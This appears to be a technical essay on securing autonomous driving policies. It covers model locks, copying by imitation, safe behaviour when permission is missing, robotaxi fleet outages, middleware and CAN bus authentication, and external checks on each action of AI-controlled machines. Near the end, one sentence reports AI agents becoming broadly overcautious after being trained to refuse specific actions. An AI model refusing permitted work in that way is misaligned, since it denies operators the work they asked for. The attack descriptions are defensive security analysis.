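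| Salvage buyer | Little if the key is inside the computer. If the driver carries the secret, the buyer needs recordings and has to retrain |
| Car thief | Nothing if the car holds the key. A secret that the driver carries should work well, because the thief has neither the time nor the data to retrain |
| Owner who wants a forbidden function | Nothing, because the owner's car has a valid key |
| Remote intruder | Nothing against false commands. It makes locked files stolen from the backend less useful |

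The reader's objection is therefore right about a key stored in the car. The lock does add some protection if the secret stays outside the car, or if a locked file leaks from a backup or a download server. It adds least against attackers who can get data, and Yan's result suggests they may not need much.

A developer could use this to decide where a lock is worth using. A fleet of driverless taxis has no drivers to carry a secret, so the operator would have to keep it on the backend or in the car. A privately owned car can require a physical key, but its manufacturer must then decide whether the protection from a thief justifies the loss of accuracy for the owner.

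### Copying by imitation

Someone with a working car may not need the weights. They can record the car's sensor inputs and driving actions while the lock is open, then train a new network to imitate the authorised policy instead of a human driver.

In *Play the Imitation Game* (2022), an early attack on driving software, Zhang, Shen and colleagues observed the inputs and outputs of the localisation software, which works out where the car is. From these they recovered the secret settings of its Kalman filter, a formula that combines readings from several sensors. Such a filter has far fewer adjustable numbers than a neural network. An attacker would be unlikely to recover the millions of weights in a whole driving policy from its behaviour, but a different set of weights that produced much the same driving would be enough.

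Cai and colleagues measured how closely a copy of an image classifier can match the original's accuracy. They collected an unprotected network's outputs for 50,000 pictures and used them to train a copy. The copy was right 85.57 per cent of the time, compared with 87.87 per cent for the original. A copy trained with 100,000 pictures from a different collection still reached 83.0 per cent.

The same two methods produced copies with only 26.48 and 26.7 per cent accuracy when used against a locked network. The attacker seems to have queried the network without the key, since the locked network scores 23.03 per cent without it. The copies had learned to give the same wrong answers. An owner's car gives correct answers, so the figures for the unprotected network better indicate what an owner or a salvage buyer with a working unit could achieve.

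A policy that decides 20 times a second produces 72,000 pairs of images and actions in an hour. Most are nearly identical because the road changes little in 50 milliseconds, and an ordinary month of driving may not include a child running into the street. A copy trained on these pairs would learn least about the rare situations on which the developer has probably spent the most. It could also drift, because a small steering error takes it to a position the original never visited, and its training data would not include how to recover from there. Only a closed-loop test would reliably reveal this drift.

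Cai and colleagues point out that a service can detect and block someone who sends it a huge number of queries. That defence does not work for a car, because a car makes 72,000 decisions an hour in normal use. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (2022) proposes poisoning the network's answers so that a copy trained on them performs badly. This method needs no key, and the paper reports a very large fall in the accuracy of copies. With a classifier, a developer may be able to falsify the scores of the losing classes and leave the winner unchanged. With a car, the answer is the steering itself, so falsifying it would make the car drive worse.

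The manufacturer can still withhold everything the policy computes except the final action. The planned path, the rejected alternatives and the predictions of other road users' behaviour are all more useful for training a copy than the steering angle alone. Keeping this information off diagnostic ports and out of logs that the owner can read would slow imitation but not prevent it.

Imitation also undermines the retraining tests' assumption that correct answers are scarce. A salvage buyer with a locked policy and access to one working car can train the policy on that car's behaviour. Testers should therefore measure $G$ with recordings from an authorised car, as well as with a small share of the original training data.

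### When anyone can download a driving model

The formula for $G$ compares a stolen policy with one trained from nothing, but an attacker may have a better alternative. Openpilot's weights are public. In late 2025 Nvidia released Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes out its reasoning as it plans a path, and allowed researchers to adapt the weights for non-commercial use. The fairer comparison is then

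$$G_{\text{open}}(n) = P_{\text{stolen}}(n) - P_{\text{open}}(n)$$

where $P_{\text{open}}$ is the performance of the best freely available model after training on the attacker's $n$ examples. As open models improve, this difference shrinks, and with it the harm that a lock could prevent by making a copy useless. A manufacturer whose policy is only slightly better than a free one has little reason to accept even a small loss of accuracy to protect it.

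A licence that releases weights only for non-commercial use affects some attackers more than others. A company that wants to sell cars cannot lawfully build its product on those weights, so it still has a reason to steal a proprietary policy, although that is also illegal. A thief or a small workshop is unlikely to care about either restriction.

An open model may also make the lock easier to remove. An attacker can use it to generate approximate paths for any recorded scene, then retrain a stolen policy on them without an authorised car. These paths would be worse than the original policy's own, but Yan's digit experiment suggests that a locked network may need only a little guidance to recover its original ability.

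Open models reduce the value of a lock against unauthorised driving much less. A free policy may be designed for different cameras, a different steering system or a human ready to take over, so a thief in a stolen car cannot simply install it and drive away. The useful policy for that thief is the one already in the vehicle, and a secret that the driver carries protects it just as well even when other models are free to download.

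## What the car should do when permission is missing

A driving policy that gives wrong outputs makes a car weighing perhaps two tonnes steer or brake wrongly, whereas wrong labels make a stolen image classifier useless to the thief without hurting anyone. The person in the car may be a thief, or the owner if the lock has failed to recognise a valid key, and other road users are at risk in either case.

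Many locks nevertheless give wrong answers by design. Like the lock by Xu and colleagues, the image-classifier lock in *ActiveGuard* (2021) gives random results to unauthorised users. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) describes similar locks on image generators, which produce poorer pictures without the key.

In a car, a small error is enough to cause a crash. Suppose that a policy running without its key turns the front wheels one degree too far to the left. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles then follows a circle with a radius $R$ of about 160 metres, ignoring tyre slip. After $t$ seconds at speed $v$, it has moved sideways by roughly

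$$y = \frac{v^2 t^2}{2R}$$

At 30 metres a second, the car moves 0.9 metres sideways in 0.57 seconds, which is enough to take a car 1.8 metres wide from the middle of a 3.6-metre lane to the line. The policy makes about 11 decisions in that time, and a person in the driver's seat has hardly begun to react.

Degraded output is less dangerous when the thief only wants a copy of the policy, because a rival company would probably try it in a simulator first and find the fault there. But a salvage buyer who fits a locked drive computer into another car might discover the fault on the road.

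The closest evidence on how a wrong key affects a moving machine comes from robot arms. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) studies policies that output numbers on a standard scale. A set of statistics, selected by a key, converts those numbers into physical movements. This key is only the name of a setting and is not secret. With the same weights, an output of 0.5 might move the arm 5 degrees under one set of statistics and 15 degrees under another. The paper treats a policy with a changed key as a different policy and recommends checking such settings before the robot moves.

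### What the rest of the car would do with bad output

A network's bad output does not always change how the car drives. Wong, Li and colleagues (*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025) tested this by placing misleading patterns in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, and observing how three complete driving systems responded. They did not test locks, but their results show what can happen after a network gives a wrong answer.

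The three systems, TCP, NEAT and Rails, came from a public competition. Patterns designed to stop the vehicle worked on all three, leaving each vehicle stationary on a straight road with its route unfinished. Patterns designed to steer the vehicle off course changed the predictions of the TCP and NEAT networks, but both vehicles stayed in their lanes.

Both networks predict waypoints, or points along the path ahead. Ordinary software called a PID controller converts the waypoints into steering and throttle commands. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target on the route, a rule steers towards the target instead. Wong and colleagues replaced the predicted direction with a constant left turn, and the vehicles still kept to their lanes. When they switched off TCP's rules, the misleading pattern pushed the vehicle out of its lane. NEAT resisted the pattern even without its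 rules, probably because of its controller.

A locked network that wrongly predicted "stop" would probably halt the car wherever it was. In a system with GPS rules, wrong steering predictions might have no visible effect, which could be more dangerous than an obvious failure. Those rules use the planned route and contain no information about pedestrians, so a stolen car might follow its route convincingly while the network that should make it brake for people produced random outputs.

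The car's behaviour could also change from street to street. Wong and colleagues calculate that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town, which leaves open what would happen in the rest. They tested only two locations, and their patterns pushed the output consistently in one direction. But a lock might produce a different error for every image, some of which a controller might smooth out.

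Some policies have no such safeguards. The policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) controls a simulated vehicle directly, 20 times a second, with no safety controller. If a developer locked that policy, every error within the vehicle's steering limits would reach the wheels.

### The missing experiment

As of late 2026, no research preprint appears to report a closed-loop test of a lock on a driving policy, either in simulation or on a road. Researchers have done more to identify stolen policies than to disable them. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) uses responses to altered inputs to recognise copies of policies trained by reinforcement learning, and *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes an ownership check for robot policies, but neither method stops a stolen copy from working.

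A research group could run the missing experiment in CARLA if it had a policy that already drives well among traffic and pedestrians. The policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* reportedly drove for hours without a collision, but the roads were empty and the only evidence is the author's own observation. The paper proposes a quantitative test, which nobody had yet run.

The researchers would drive the same set of unfamiliar routes under each of these conditions:

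| Run | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Original policy without a lock | The normal rate of collisions and unfinished routes |
| Locked policy with the right key | What the lock costs authorised users in safety and delay |
| Locked policy with a wrong key or none | How far a thief could drive, and how dangerously |
| Right key removed halfway through the route | Whether the car reaches a safe stop |
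| Wrong key, with GPS rules switched off | How much those rules hide or correct the network's errors |
| Locked policy after retraining on an attacker's recordings | Whether the lock survives an attempt to remove it |

CARLA's competition software already records completed routes, departures from the route and lane infractions. To evaluate a lock, the researchers should also report the distance driven before the first collision and the number of collisions per kilometre. A test that counted only completed routes would give a policy that never moves the same score as one that drives two kilometres and hits a cyclist before finishing its route.

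*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes further metrics for robots that would suit cars: the share of unauthorised actions the system blocks, the share of legitimate actions it rejects, and the time it takes to decide. At 30 metres a second, an extra 10 milliseconds per decision adds 0.3 metres to the stopping distance.

The runs with the right key would have to be long, because collisions should be rare. If a car drives $n$ kilometres without a collision, its true collision rate is below about $3/n$ per kilometre with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a locked policy has less than one collision in 10,000 kilometres would therefore require 30,000 kilometres without a collision. At 30 kilometres an hour that is 1,000 hours of simulated driving, which the researchers could divide among many computers.

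### Stopping without a working policy

If the lock spoils the network's output as soon as permission disappears, the car cannot pull over when it needs to. The designer can prevent this in two ways. The trusted execution environment can keep supplying the values that unlock the network until the car has parked, or the car can carry a simpler, unlocked policy that can only pull the car over.

In either design, ordinary software should detect that permission is missing and choose the response, and a working policy should carry out that response. Spoiled output is then a last resort, used only when a copy is running outside the car or someone has bypassed that software.

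Such software could act on the "reject" output from Yan's lock, but that lock still let through about 0.8 per cent of pictures when there was no key. At 20 pictures a second, a driving policy with that failure rate would produce an ordinary-looking command about every six seconds. The software should therefore treat a run of rejections as final and ignore any commands that follow.

The best response depends on whether the car is moving and whether anyone inside can drive.

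| Response | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | A parked car with no valid key | A flat battery in the key can strand the owner |
| Finish the trip | A taxi with a passenger, or permission that expires on the way | A thief may reach their destination |
| Limit speed or area | A car that cannot confirm its permission | A slow car is a hazard on a motorway |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Clear evidence of theft, with somewhere safe to stop nearby | There may be no safe place, and the car may block traffic |
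| Hand over to a person | A car with an alert, licensed driver at the wheel | There may be no driver, or remote staff may be busy |

Refusing to start is the safest way to deny permission, and cars have long done it. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) describes the immobiliser, which sends a challenge to a chip in the key at ignition and keeps the engine off unless it gets the correct response. A manufacturer could apply the same check only to automated driving. An owner with a faulty token could then still drive by hand. A thief with the door key could too, but could not use the learned policy.

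Once the car is moving, the designer must weigh the chance of theft against the danger of stopping. A missing reply from a server is weak evidence of theft, because tunnels and network faults also cause it. A signed message from the owner's account reporting the car stolen is much stronger evidence, but even then the car should leave a motorway before it stops, if it can. Slowing down in the meantime makes a crash less severe, because a car at 30 kilometres an hour has 9 per cent of the kinetic energy it has at 100.

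If an owner crosses a border into a jurisdiction where a driving function is illegal, the car can hand control to them, provided it gives enough warning. A level 4 taxi cannot rely on its passengers to take over, because they may be children or may never have learned to drive.

### How often to check

Frequent checks catch a thief sooner, but each check is another chance to refuse someone who has permission. For a fleet of $N$ cars that each drive $h$ hours a day, the expected number of false refusals a day is

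$$F = 3600\,N\,h\,f\,p$$

where $f$ is the number of checks a second and $p$ the chance that a check wrongly fails.

If a car checks for permission ten times a second and one check in a million wrongly refuses it, the car will have a false refusal on average every 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have 1,000 cars × 10 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 10 checks per second × 0.000001 = 360 false refusals a day.

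The table compares this with other intervals, using the same fleet and error rate and assuming two starts and 20 trips per car each day.

| Check | Checks a day across the fleet | False refusals | State of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| At start-up | 2,000 | One every 500 days | Parked |
| Before each trip | 20,000 | One every 50 days | Stationary |
| Ten times a second | 360 million | 360 a day | Usually moving |
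| For every image, at 20 a second | 720 million | 720 a day | Usually moving |

Checking permission every few minutes would still catch someone who takes over the car during a trip, at far lower risk than checking it for every image, particularly if one failed check only prompts another. Checking for every image would cut off a thief almost at once, but a thief gains almost nothing from an extra minute of driving.

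The car could also wait for several failures in a row before responding. This would prevent it from reacting to brief faults, but it would still need a safe response to long ones. Radio interference may last for several seconds, and a token with a flat battery fails every check until someone replaces it. Faults like these make consecutive failures much more likely than they would be if errors were independent. In that case, three in a row would have a chance of one in a million million million, and the fleet would go millions of years without one.

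The error rate depends on what the car checks. A cryptographic calculation almost never goes wrong, so most false refusals from a cryptographic check would come from problems with radios, batteries and clocks. Recognising drivers by their driving style is much less reliable. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* reports accuracies of about 88 to 99 per cent in earlier work. A method that wrongly refused the owner in 1 per cent of checks would do so about six times in a ten-hour day, even at one check a minute. Driving-style recognition also needs a human driver, so it can't protect a car that is driving itself.

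A lock inside the network has to check permission with every image. Yan reports a rejection rate of 0.000 for the locked digit classifier when it had the right key. Rounding could hide a rate of almost 0.0005, which at 20 images a second would mean a false rejection about every 100 seconds. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million pictures without a rejection. That is 42 hours of driving at 20 images a second, and in practice more, because successive images are so similar.

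### When a whole fleet stops

The formula counts refusals but does not account for whether they happen at the same time. If every car depends on the same remote service, one fault in that service can affect them all at once.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But so many requests arrived together that replies slowed, and cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

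Such queues grow quickly. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute but receive 150, then after ten minutes 500 requests are waiting, and a new one takes five minutes to reach the front. A manufacturer that relied on remote staff to resolve doubtful permissions would face the same problem whenever a fault made many permissions doubtful at once.

A more serious stoppage occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu halted in traffic. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles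 rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

Handing over to a person worked badly that night. One passenger needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which told him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive it to a safe place, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, another passenger's car moved to the roadside by itself, but only after nearly two hours.

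Reports conflict on the cause of the stoppage. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes it to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre that stopped each car where it was. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had ordered moving cars to stop so they could collect data. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had not published an explanation by early September.

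The stoppage also affected other companies. China suspended new permits for driverless cars (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). It lifted the suspension only in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Baidu's cars returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August.

A draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June, addresses this kind of failure. According to 凤凰网, it requires an automated car to use its onboard system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. A permission server is a remote service that can also fail. If cars treated a missing response as a refusal and stopped immediately, an outage could repeat what happened in Wuhan, even if nobody had tried to steal a car.

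A car can avoid that by storing a signed permission before it sets off and relying on it if the connection drops, for a period the manufacturer has to choose. If hundreds of cars receive a genuine refusal, they should finish their trips and then refuse to start again, unless there is an immediate danger, because pulling over all at once could block the roads that ambulances and police need.

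## Checking who may command the car

A model lock protects a driving policy's weights, but an intruder can command a car without access to them. The intruder can give the authorised policy a new destination, or bypass the policy and send steering or braking messages directly to the control units. In the miniature vehicle's formula, $a = \pi_\theta(I, c)$, these attacks supply the command $c$ or the action $a$, while the lock protects only the weights $\theta$.

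The car therefore has to check who sent a command and whether they may give it, starting inside the drive computer.

### Permissions between software modules

Driving software often consists of separate programs, or modules, for tasks such as finding the car's position, detecting obstacles and planning a path. The modules exchange messages through middleware, a software layer between them and the operating system. A module publishes messages on a named topic, and every module that subscribes to the topic receives them.

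Much driving software uses middleware called the Robot Operating System (ROS), whose designers did not consider security (Gao, Wang and colleagues, *Autonomous Driving Security*, 2021). Basic ROS lets any module publish on any topic (a named message channel), so an intruder who took over a camera's software could publish steering commands. A security extension gives each module a certificate and a list of topics it may use.

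*AVGuardian*, a 2020 study by Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues, showed that such a list can still grant far too much access. The study examined version 5.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which had about 400,000 lines of code, 20 modules and 71 topics. A single message can have dozens of fields, and permission to use a topic covers all of them. For example, a module that only passes on the car's position may also be able to change it.

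Their analysis tool followed each field along every path the program could take. It counted a permission as excessive if a module received a field it never used, or could change a field it only copied from another message. The tool found 581 excess permissions. Modules never used 520 of the 749 fields they received, and they only copied 61 of the 203 fields they published.

Hong and colleagues checked these findings by running the modules on recordings from four test drives and on more than 10,000 artificial values for each field, then inspecting the remaining cases by hand. They found no case in which the tool had wrongly called a permission excessive, a mistake that could stop a module from working if the permission were removed. The tool missed fewer than 1.7 per cent of the excess permissions.

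To show the consequences of excess permissions, the researchers assumed that an attacker controlled one module and that the topic lists worked correctly. In Apollo's simulator, excess permissions in the software for a satellite receiver let the attacker make an obstacle appear to be in another lane. Excess permissions in the software for a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, let the attacker remove obstacles from view. The simulated car crashed in both cases. The attacker could also read the vehicle identification number, which can be used to find the owner's personal details.

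Baidu's Apollo team confirmed that the attacks were valid under these assumptions. The team thought the excess permissions probably arose because it had provided a broad, uniform set of messages to attract outside contributors.

Hong and colleagues also built a defence into the middleware, so that developers would not have to rewrite the modules. Before sending a message, the middleware blanks any field the receiver does not need. If a module should pass a value on unchanged, the original source signs the value and the final receiver checks the signature. If the check fails, the receiver requests the latest value from the source.

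The defence increased the average delay between a position estimate and the resulting control command from 110 to 118 milliseconds, and to 138 in the worst case. At 30 metres a second, the car travels an extra 0.24 metres on average and 0.84 metres in the worst case. Creating signatures accounted for 72 per cent of the added delay. The prototype used 1,024-bit keys. Hong and colleagues suggest longer keys against stronger attackers, but these would take more time.

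The signature also includes the time, so an attacker cannot save a genuine value and send it later. In the hardest test, the attacker repeated the value immediately before the current one. A time limit that caught 99 per cent of these repeats also rejected up to 5.5 per cent of genuine values. The obstacle-moving attack would have needed values at least four seconds old, which the defence caught without false alarms.

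Field permissions cannot stop a module from publishing false data in a field it is allowed to write. A planning module must be able to set the path, so an intruder who controls it can publish a dangerous path with a valid signature. This limitation matters more for learned driving policies, which often replace several modules with one network. Hong and colleagues studied only software with separate modules. A single network has fewer internal messages to protect, but the program that runs it needs permission to command the car.

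### Later findings on Apollo and Autoware

Hong and colleagues built their prototype for ROS, so it would need adapting to Cyber RT, Apollo's middleware. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022), which modelled version 7.0.0, notes that Cyber RT allows several modules to publish on the same topic. A receiver therefore cannot identify a message's sender from its topic alone.

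Autoware, another open-source driving system, had similar excess permissions when Hong and colleagues examined it. One module's job was only to forward commands, but it could also change their steering, braking and emergency fields. Autoware now runs on ROS 2, which has optional security features. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026) reports that unless these are set up, any program with access to the messaging network can publish messages or change settings.

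Developers may not notice that these checks are missing. Haque and colleagues list 18 types of weakness in driving software, including safety-critical functions that anyone can call and unverified remote input. Neither of these can be written as a rule for the usual code-scanning tools. Three such tools found none of 46 known weaknesses in Autoware, and a fourth found one while raising 1,301 alerts. Language models flagged up to 76 per cent, but that figure covers weaknesses in general and does not measure how well the models find missing permission checks.

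After the security features are switched on, someone still has to write the permissions. *SROS2* (2022) describes tools that generate them from the connections between modules in a running system. This saves work, but it would probably preserve the problem Hong and colleagues found, because a module that already receives too much data would get permission to keep receiving it. The tools could also miss a connection that modules use only in an emergency, so developers should test the permissions during a simulated fault as well as in normal driving.

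*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) warns that attackers can defeat the ROS 2 rules with out-of-date permission files. The middleware also cannot control data that bypasses it. *Privaros* (2020), a study of delivery drones, points out that modules can exchange data directly through shared memory, files or network connections. The operating system has to restrict those routes separately.

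### Authenticated messages on the CAN bus

A command that leaves the drive computer reaches the steering and brakes over the CAN bus, which Bosch developed in 1983. An attacker then needed special equipment and physical access to the vehicle, and security was not a concern. Internet connections later removed the need for physical access. In 2015 the researchers Miller and Valasek controlled a car remotely, as Rosenstatter, Sandberg and Olovsson (2019) note in *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles*.

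A year later, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab took over the gateway of a Tesla Model S, the unit that passes messages between the car's internal networks. The gateway had accepted altered software. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) reports that the researchers could then send messages to the control units and disable critical systems. Tesla responded with stricter controls on network access and better authentication of CAN commands.

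AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers, publishes a standard way to authenticate these messages. The sender and receiver share a secret key $K$, and the sender attaches a short code to each message:

$$\text{code} = \text{first } b \text{ bits of } \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{message type},\ \text{data},\ \text{counter})$$

MAC stands for message authentication code, a value that nobody should be able to predict without the key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The counter rises with every message, so a recording of an old message fails the check.

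AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) includes a profile with a 24-bit code and 8 bits of the counter, which together use half of the 64 bits a classic CAN message can carry. A 24-bit code has about 16.8 million (2²⁴) possible values. If an attacker sent 1,000 random forgeries a second and the receiver never reacted, one would succeed after about 4.7 hours on average.

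AUTOSAR notes that the US standards institute NIST generally considers codes of 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing. A 64-bit code would fill a classic CAN message, leaving no room for the command. The manufacturer can send the code in a separate message, use a network that allows longer messages, or use a shorter code and limit the number of guesses.

If the receiver allows only 100 rejected messages per trip, an attacker's chance of success falls to about one in 168,000 per trip. When that limit is reached, the receiver should report the attack and let the car make a controlled stop. It must still accept steering messages with valid codes during the stop, because otherwise an attacker could disable the steering by sending messages with invalid codes.

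The harm from one successful forgery depends on the command. If a car sends 100 steering messages a second, the next genuine message would replace a forged one after 10 milliseconds. A single message that unlocks the doors or puts a control unit into diagnostic mode can have a lasting effect. Manufacturers should therefore use longer codes for such commands. These commands are rare, so the extra length hardly matters.

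Counters can also cause genuine messages to fail. To save space, the sender transmits only the last few bits, and the receiver works out the rest from the last valid message. Rosenstatter and colleagues analysed another AUTOSAR profile, which has a 28-bit code. In their example, the receiver has an 8-bit message counter, gets the last 2 bits with each message and may retry twice. It can recover if it receives one of the next

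$$2^2 + 2 \times 2^2 = 12$$

messages. At 50 messages a second, that is an interruption of 240 milliseconds. After a longer one, the receiver may reject every message until the next scheduled synchronisation, up to 5.1 seconds after the last valid message. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers about 150 metres in that time. Rosenstatter and colleagues propose letting the receiver request synchronisation at once, which the existing profile does not allow.

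Message authentication stops a device plugged into the CAN bus from impersonating the drive computer, provided the device does not have the key. It does little against an intruder who controls the drive computer itself, because that computer can attach a valid code to any command. If the steering, brakes and door locks all share one key, an intruder who takes over the door locks can also forge steering commands, so each important connection needs its own key.

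### A key for each function

Authenticating the drive computer does not show whether the person in the car is allowed to use automated driving. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that sets standards for security hardware, describes a system that gives each function its own key. The keys stay in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, which is hard to open or read from outside.

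The driver's phone holds a separate secret key. The backend issues a signed access rule that links this phone to a function in the car, and the phone stores the rule. When the driver requests the function over Bluetooth, the chip checks the backend's signature and sends the phone a fresh challenge. If the phone signs the challenge correctly, the chip lets the car use the function's key. All this works without an internet connection, and the rule can include an expiry time or a maximum number of uses.

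Separate keys allow different people to have different permissions. An owner could use automated driving while a teenage child could only drive manually, and a garage could access the diagnostic functions but not send the car anywhere. The owner may also pass a permission on to someone else, but only within the limits the backend set.

The Trusted Computing Group tested the idea with a small hobby computer, a security chip and two Android phones. Its examples are access to the car and entertainment functions, not automated driving. The published account gives no timings.

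The automated-driving key needs to do more than set a "permitted" signal for other software to read, because devices have falsified such signals in Teslas. The manufacturer could instead use the key to authenticate the driving policy's messages to the steering and brakes. An owner who altered the entitlement in the drive computer would still be unable to produce valid messages. The chip would have to keep the key available until the car had parked, even if the phone's battery ran out on a motorway.

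This arrangement would protect the function better than a lock in the network because it does not depend on how well the policy resists retraining. But it would not keep the weights secret, and someone who took over the drive computer during an authorised trip could still misuse the key while the chip allowed its use.

### Commands from outside the car

Owners, dealers, support staff and remote operators can all have legitimate reasons to send a car commands. They send them through the backend, often using a website or phone app. The backend has to check who is making each request and whether that person may send that command to that car. If it omits the second check, anyone with a genuine account may be able to command a stranger's car.

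*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of machines that rely on remote computing, recommends basing access roles on the physical consequences of commands. A support worker who looks up a car's battery level does not need permission to move the car. A dealer who prepares cars for sale might need permission to unlock those in stock, but that permission should end when the customer takes the car home.

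The connection can also limit what a remote user can reach. *ROS2 Connect* (2026), a system for operating robots over the internet, exchanges only login messages until the user presents a valid token. It then forwards only the message types its administrator has listed. For a driverless taxi, the list might include replies to the car's queries about a blocked road, but not steering commands.

A command with a valid signature can still be unsafe. According to the 2025 review, an authenticated command may be out of date or based on corrupted data. If a remote operator tells a taxi to proceed and the message arrives five seconds late, a pedestrian may have stepped into the road by then. Each command should therefore name one car and one action, carry a number that the backend never reuses, and expire within seconds if it concerns traffic. The car also needs to compare the command with what its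 own sensors detect.

Short-lived credentials reduce the damage when someone steals a login, because a credential that lasts 15 minutes gives an intruder far less time than one that lasts a year. An intruder can still do a great deal in 15 minutes if one account can command the whole fleet, so operators can also limit how many cars each account can command in a given period. In a fleet of 10,000, an account that can stop only 20 cars an hour can affect at most 0.2 per cent of them in the first hour.

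A command sent to many cars at once should need approval from two people with separate credentials. This protects against a stolen login, a dishonest employee and an honest mistake. According to one preliminary account, the Wuhan stoppage happened because Baidu's own engineers ordered moving cars to stop. A second person might have questioned such an order.

If only the backend checks for the two approvals, an intruder who controls the backend can skip the check. So the car should verify both signatures itself, and the two approvers should keep their signing keys on separate devices. The table shows how a manufacturer might apply these limits.

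| Command | Who approves it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a parked car | The owner, or support staff after the owner's request | One car; expires within a minute |
| Answer a taxi's question about the road | The operator assigned to that taxi | Listed answers only; expires within seconds |
| Bring one car to a safe stop | The owner or one trained operator | The car chooses where to stop |
| Change which functions a car may use | The backend, after a purchase or legal change | Takes effect while the car is parked |
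| Stop or update many cars | Two people with separate signing keys | A small group first, then a pause to check the results |

One trained operator should be able to stop a single car in an emergency without waiting for a colleague. A danger to the whole fleet is harder to handle because getting a second approval takes time. To reduce this delay, the manufacturer can keep two approvers on duty at all hours and rehearse the procedure. It also needs to record each command, who approved it and which version of the driving policy carried it out, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

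Vehicle rules already require some of this organisation. UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity, UN Regulation 156 covers software updates, and ISO/SAE 21434 is an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. According to Haque and colleagues, current frameworks require manufacturers to have processes for managing a vehicle's software throughout its life. A driving policy is part of that software, so a manufacturer should treat new weights as a software update, even if nothing else changes. These processes do not in themselves settle technical questions, such as how long a CAN code should be or how many cars one account may command.

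### Approving each action

The checks so far establish who may give a command, but an authorised policy can still choose a dangerous action. Proposals published in 2026 would check each action of an AI-controlled machine before the machine carries it out. In a literature review, Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, describes the decision as

$$\rho = G(a, s, C, e)$$

where $a$ is the proposed action, $s$ the machine's estimate of its surroundings, $C$ the limits it must respect and $e$ the evidence that the estimate is reliable. The result $\rho$ is one of five decisions: allow the action, change it, block it, switch to a fallback or refer it to a person.

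One example is a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres a second. It takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres. It therefore needs

$$1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.95$$

metres to stop. If its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear space, the check should refuse the movement, however confident the network is. This is the stopping-distance calculation for cars with a margin added, and ordinary software can do it quickly.

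This mainly tests whether an action is safe now. A stolen car that keeps to the speed limit and avoids pedestrians would pass almost every part of it. Or's list of checks does include task permissions and fleet rules, so a manufacturer could extend the limits $C$ to cover the sender's identity and the car's entitlement. But Or, the chief executive of STATE16, reports no experiment with such a check on a car or any other machine.

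*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to who granted permission. It proposes a signed record of what a robot may do, which stays the same while the robot learns. A program outside the network checks the effect of each proposed action and blocks any that the record does not allow. Only a change signed with the operator's key can widen the robot's authority. Under this scheme, an update could teach a car's policy to drive in a new city without giving it permission to drive there.

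Researchers who taught AI agents to refuse certain actions found in tests that the agents became more cautious in general instead of following the operator's specific rule. This is part of their reason for keeping the check outside the network, and it gives car makers another reason to keep entitlements in ordinary software.

Checking every action brings back the problem of false refusals, so authorisation and safety checks should run at different rates. The car can verify the sender once for each command and the driver's permission at the start of a trip, while checking speed, distance and location continuously. If a safety check fails, the car should brake or take a safer path immediately, but it need not do so when only permission is missing.

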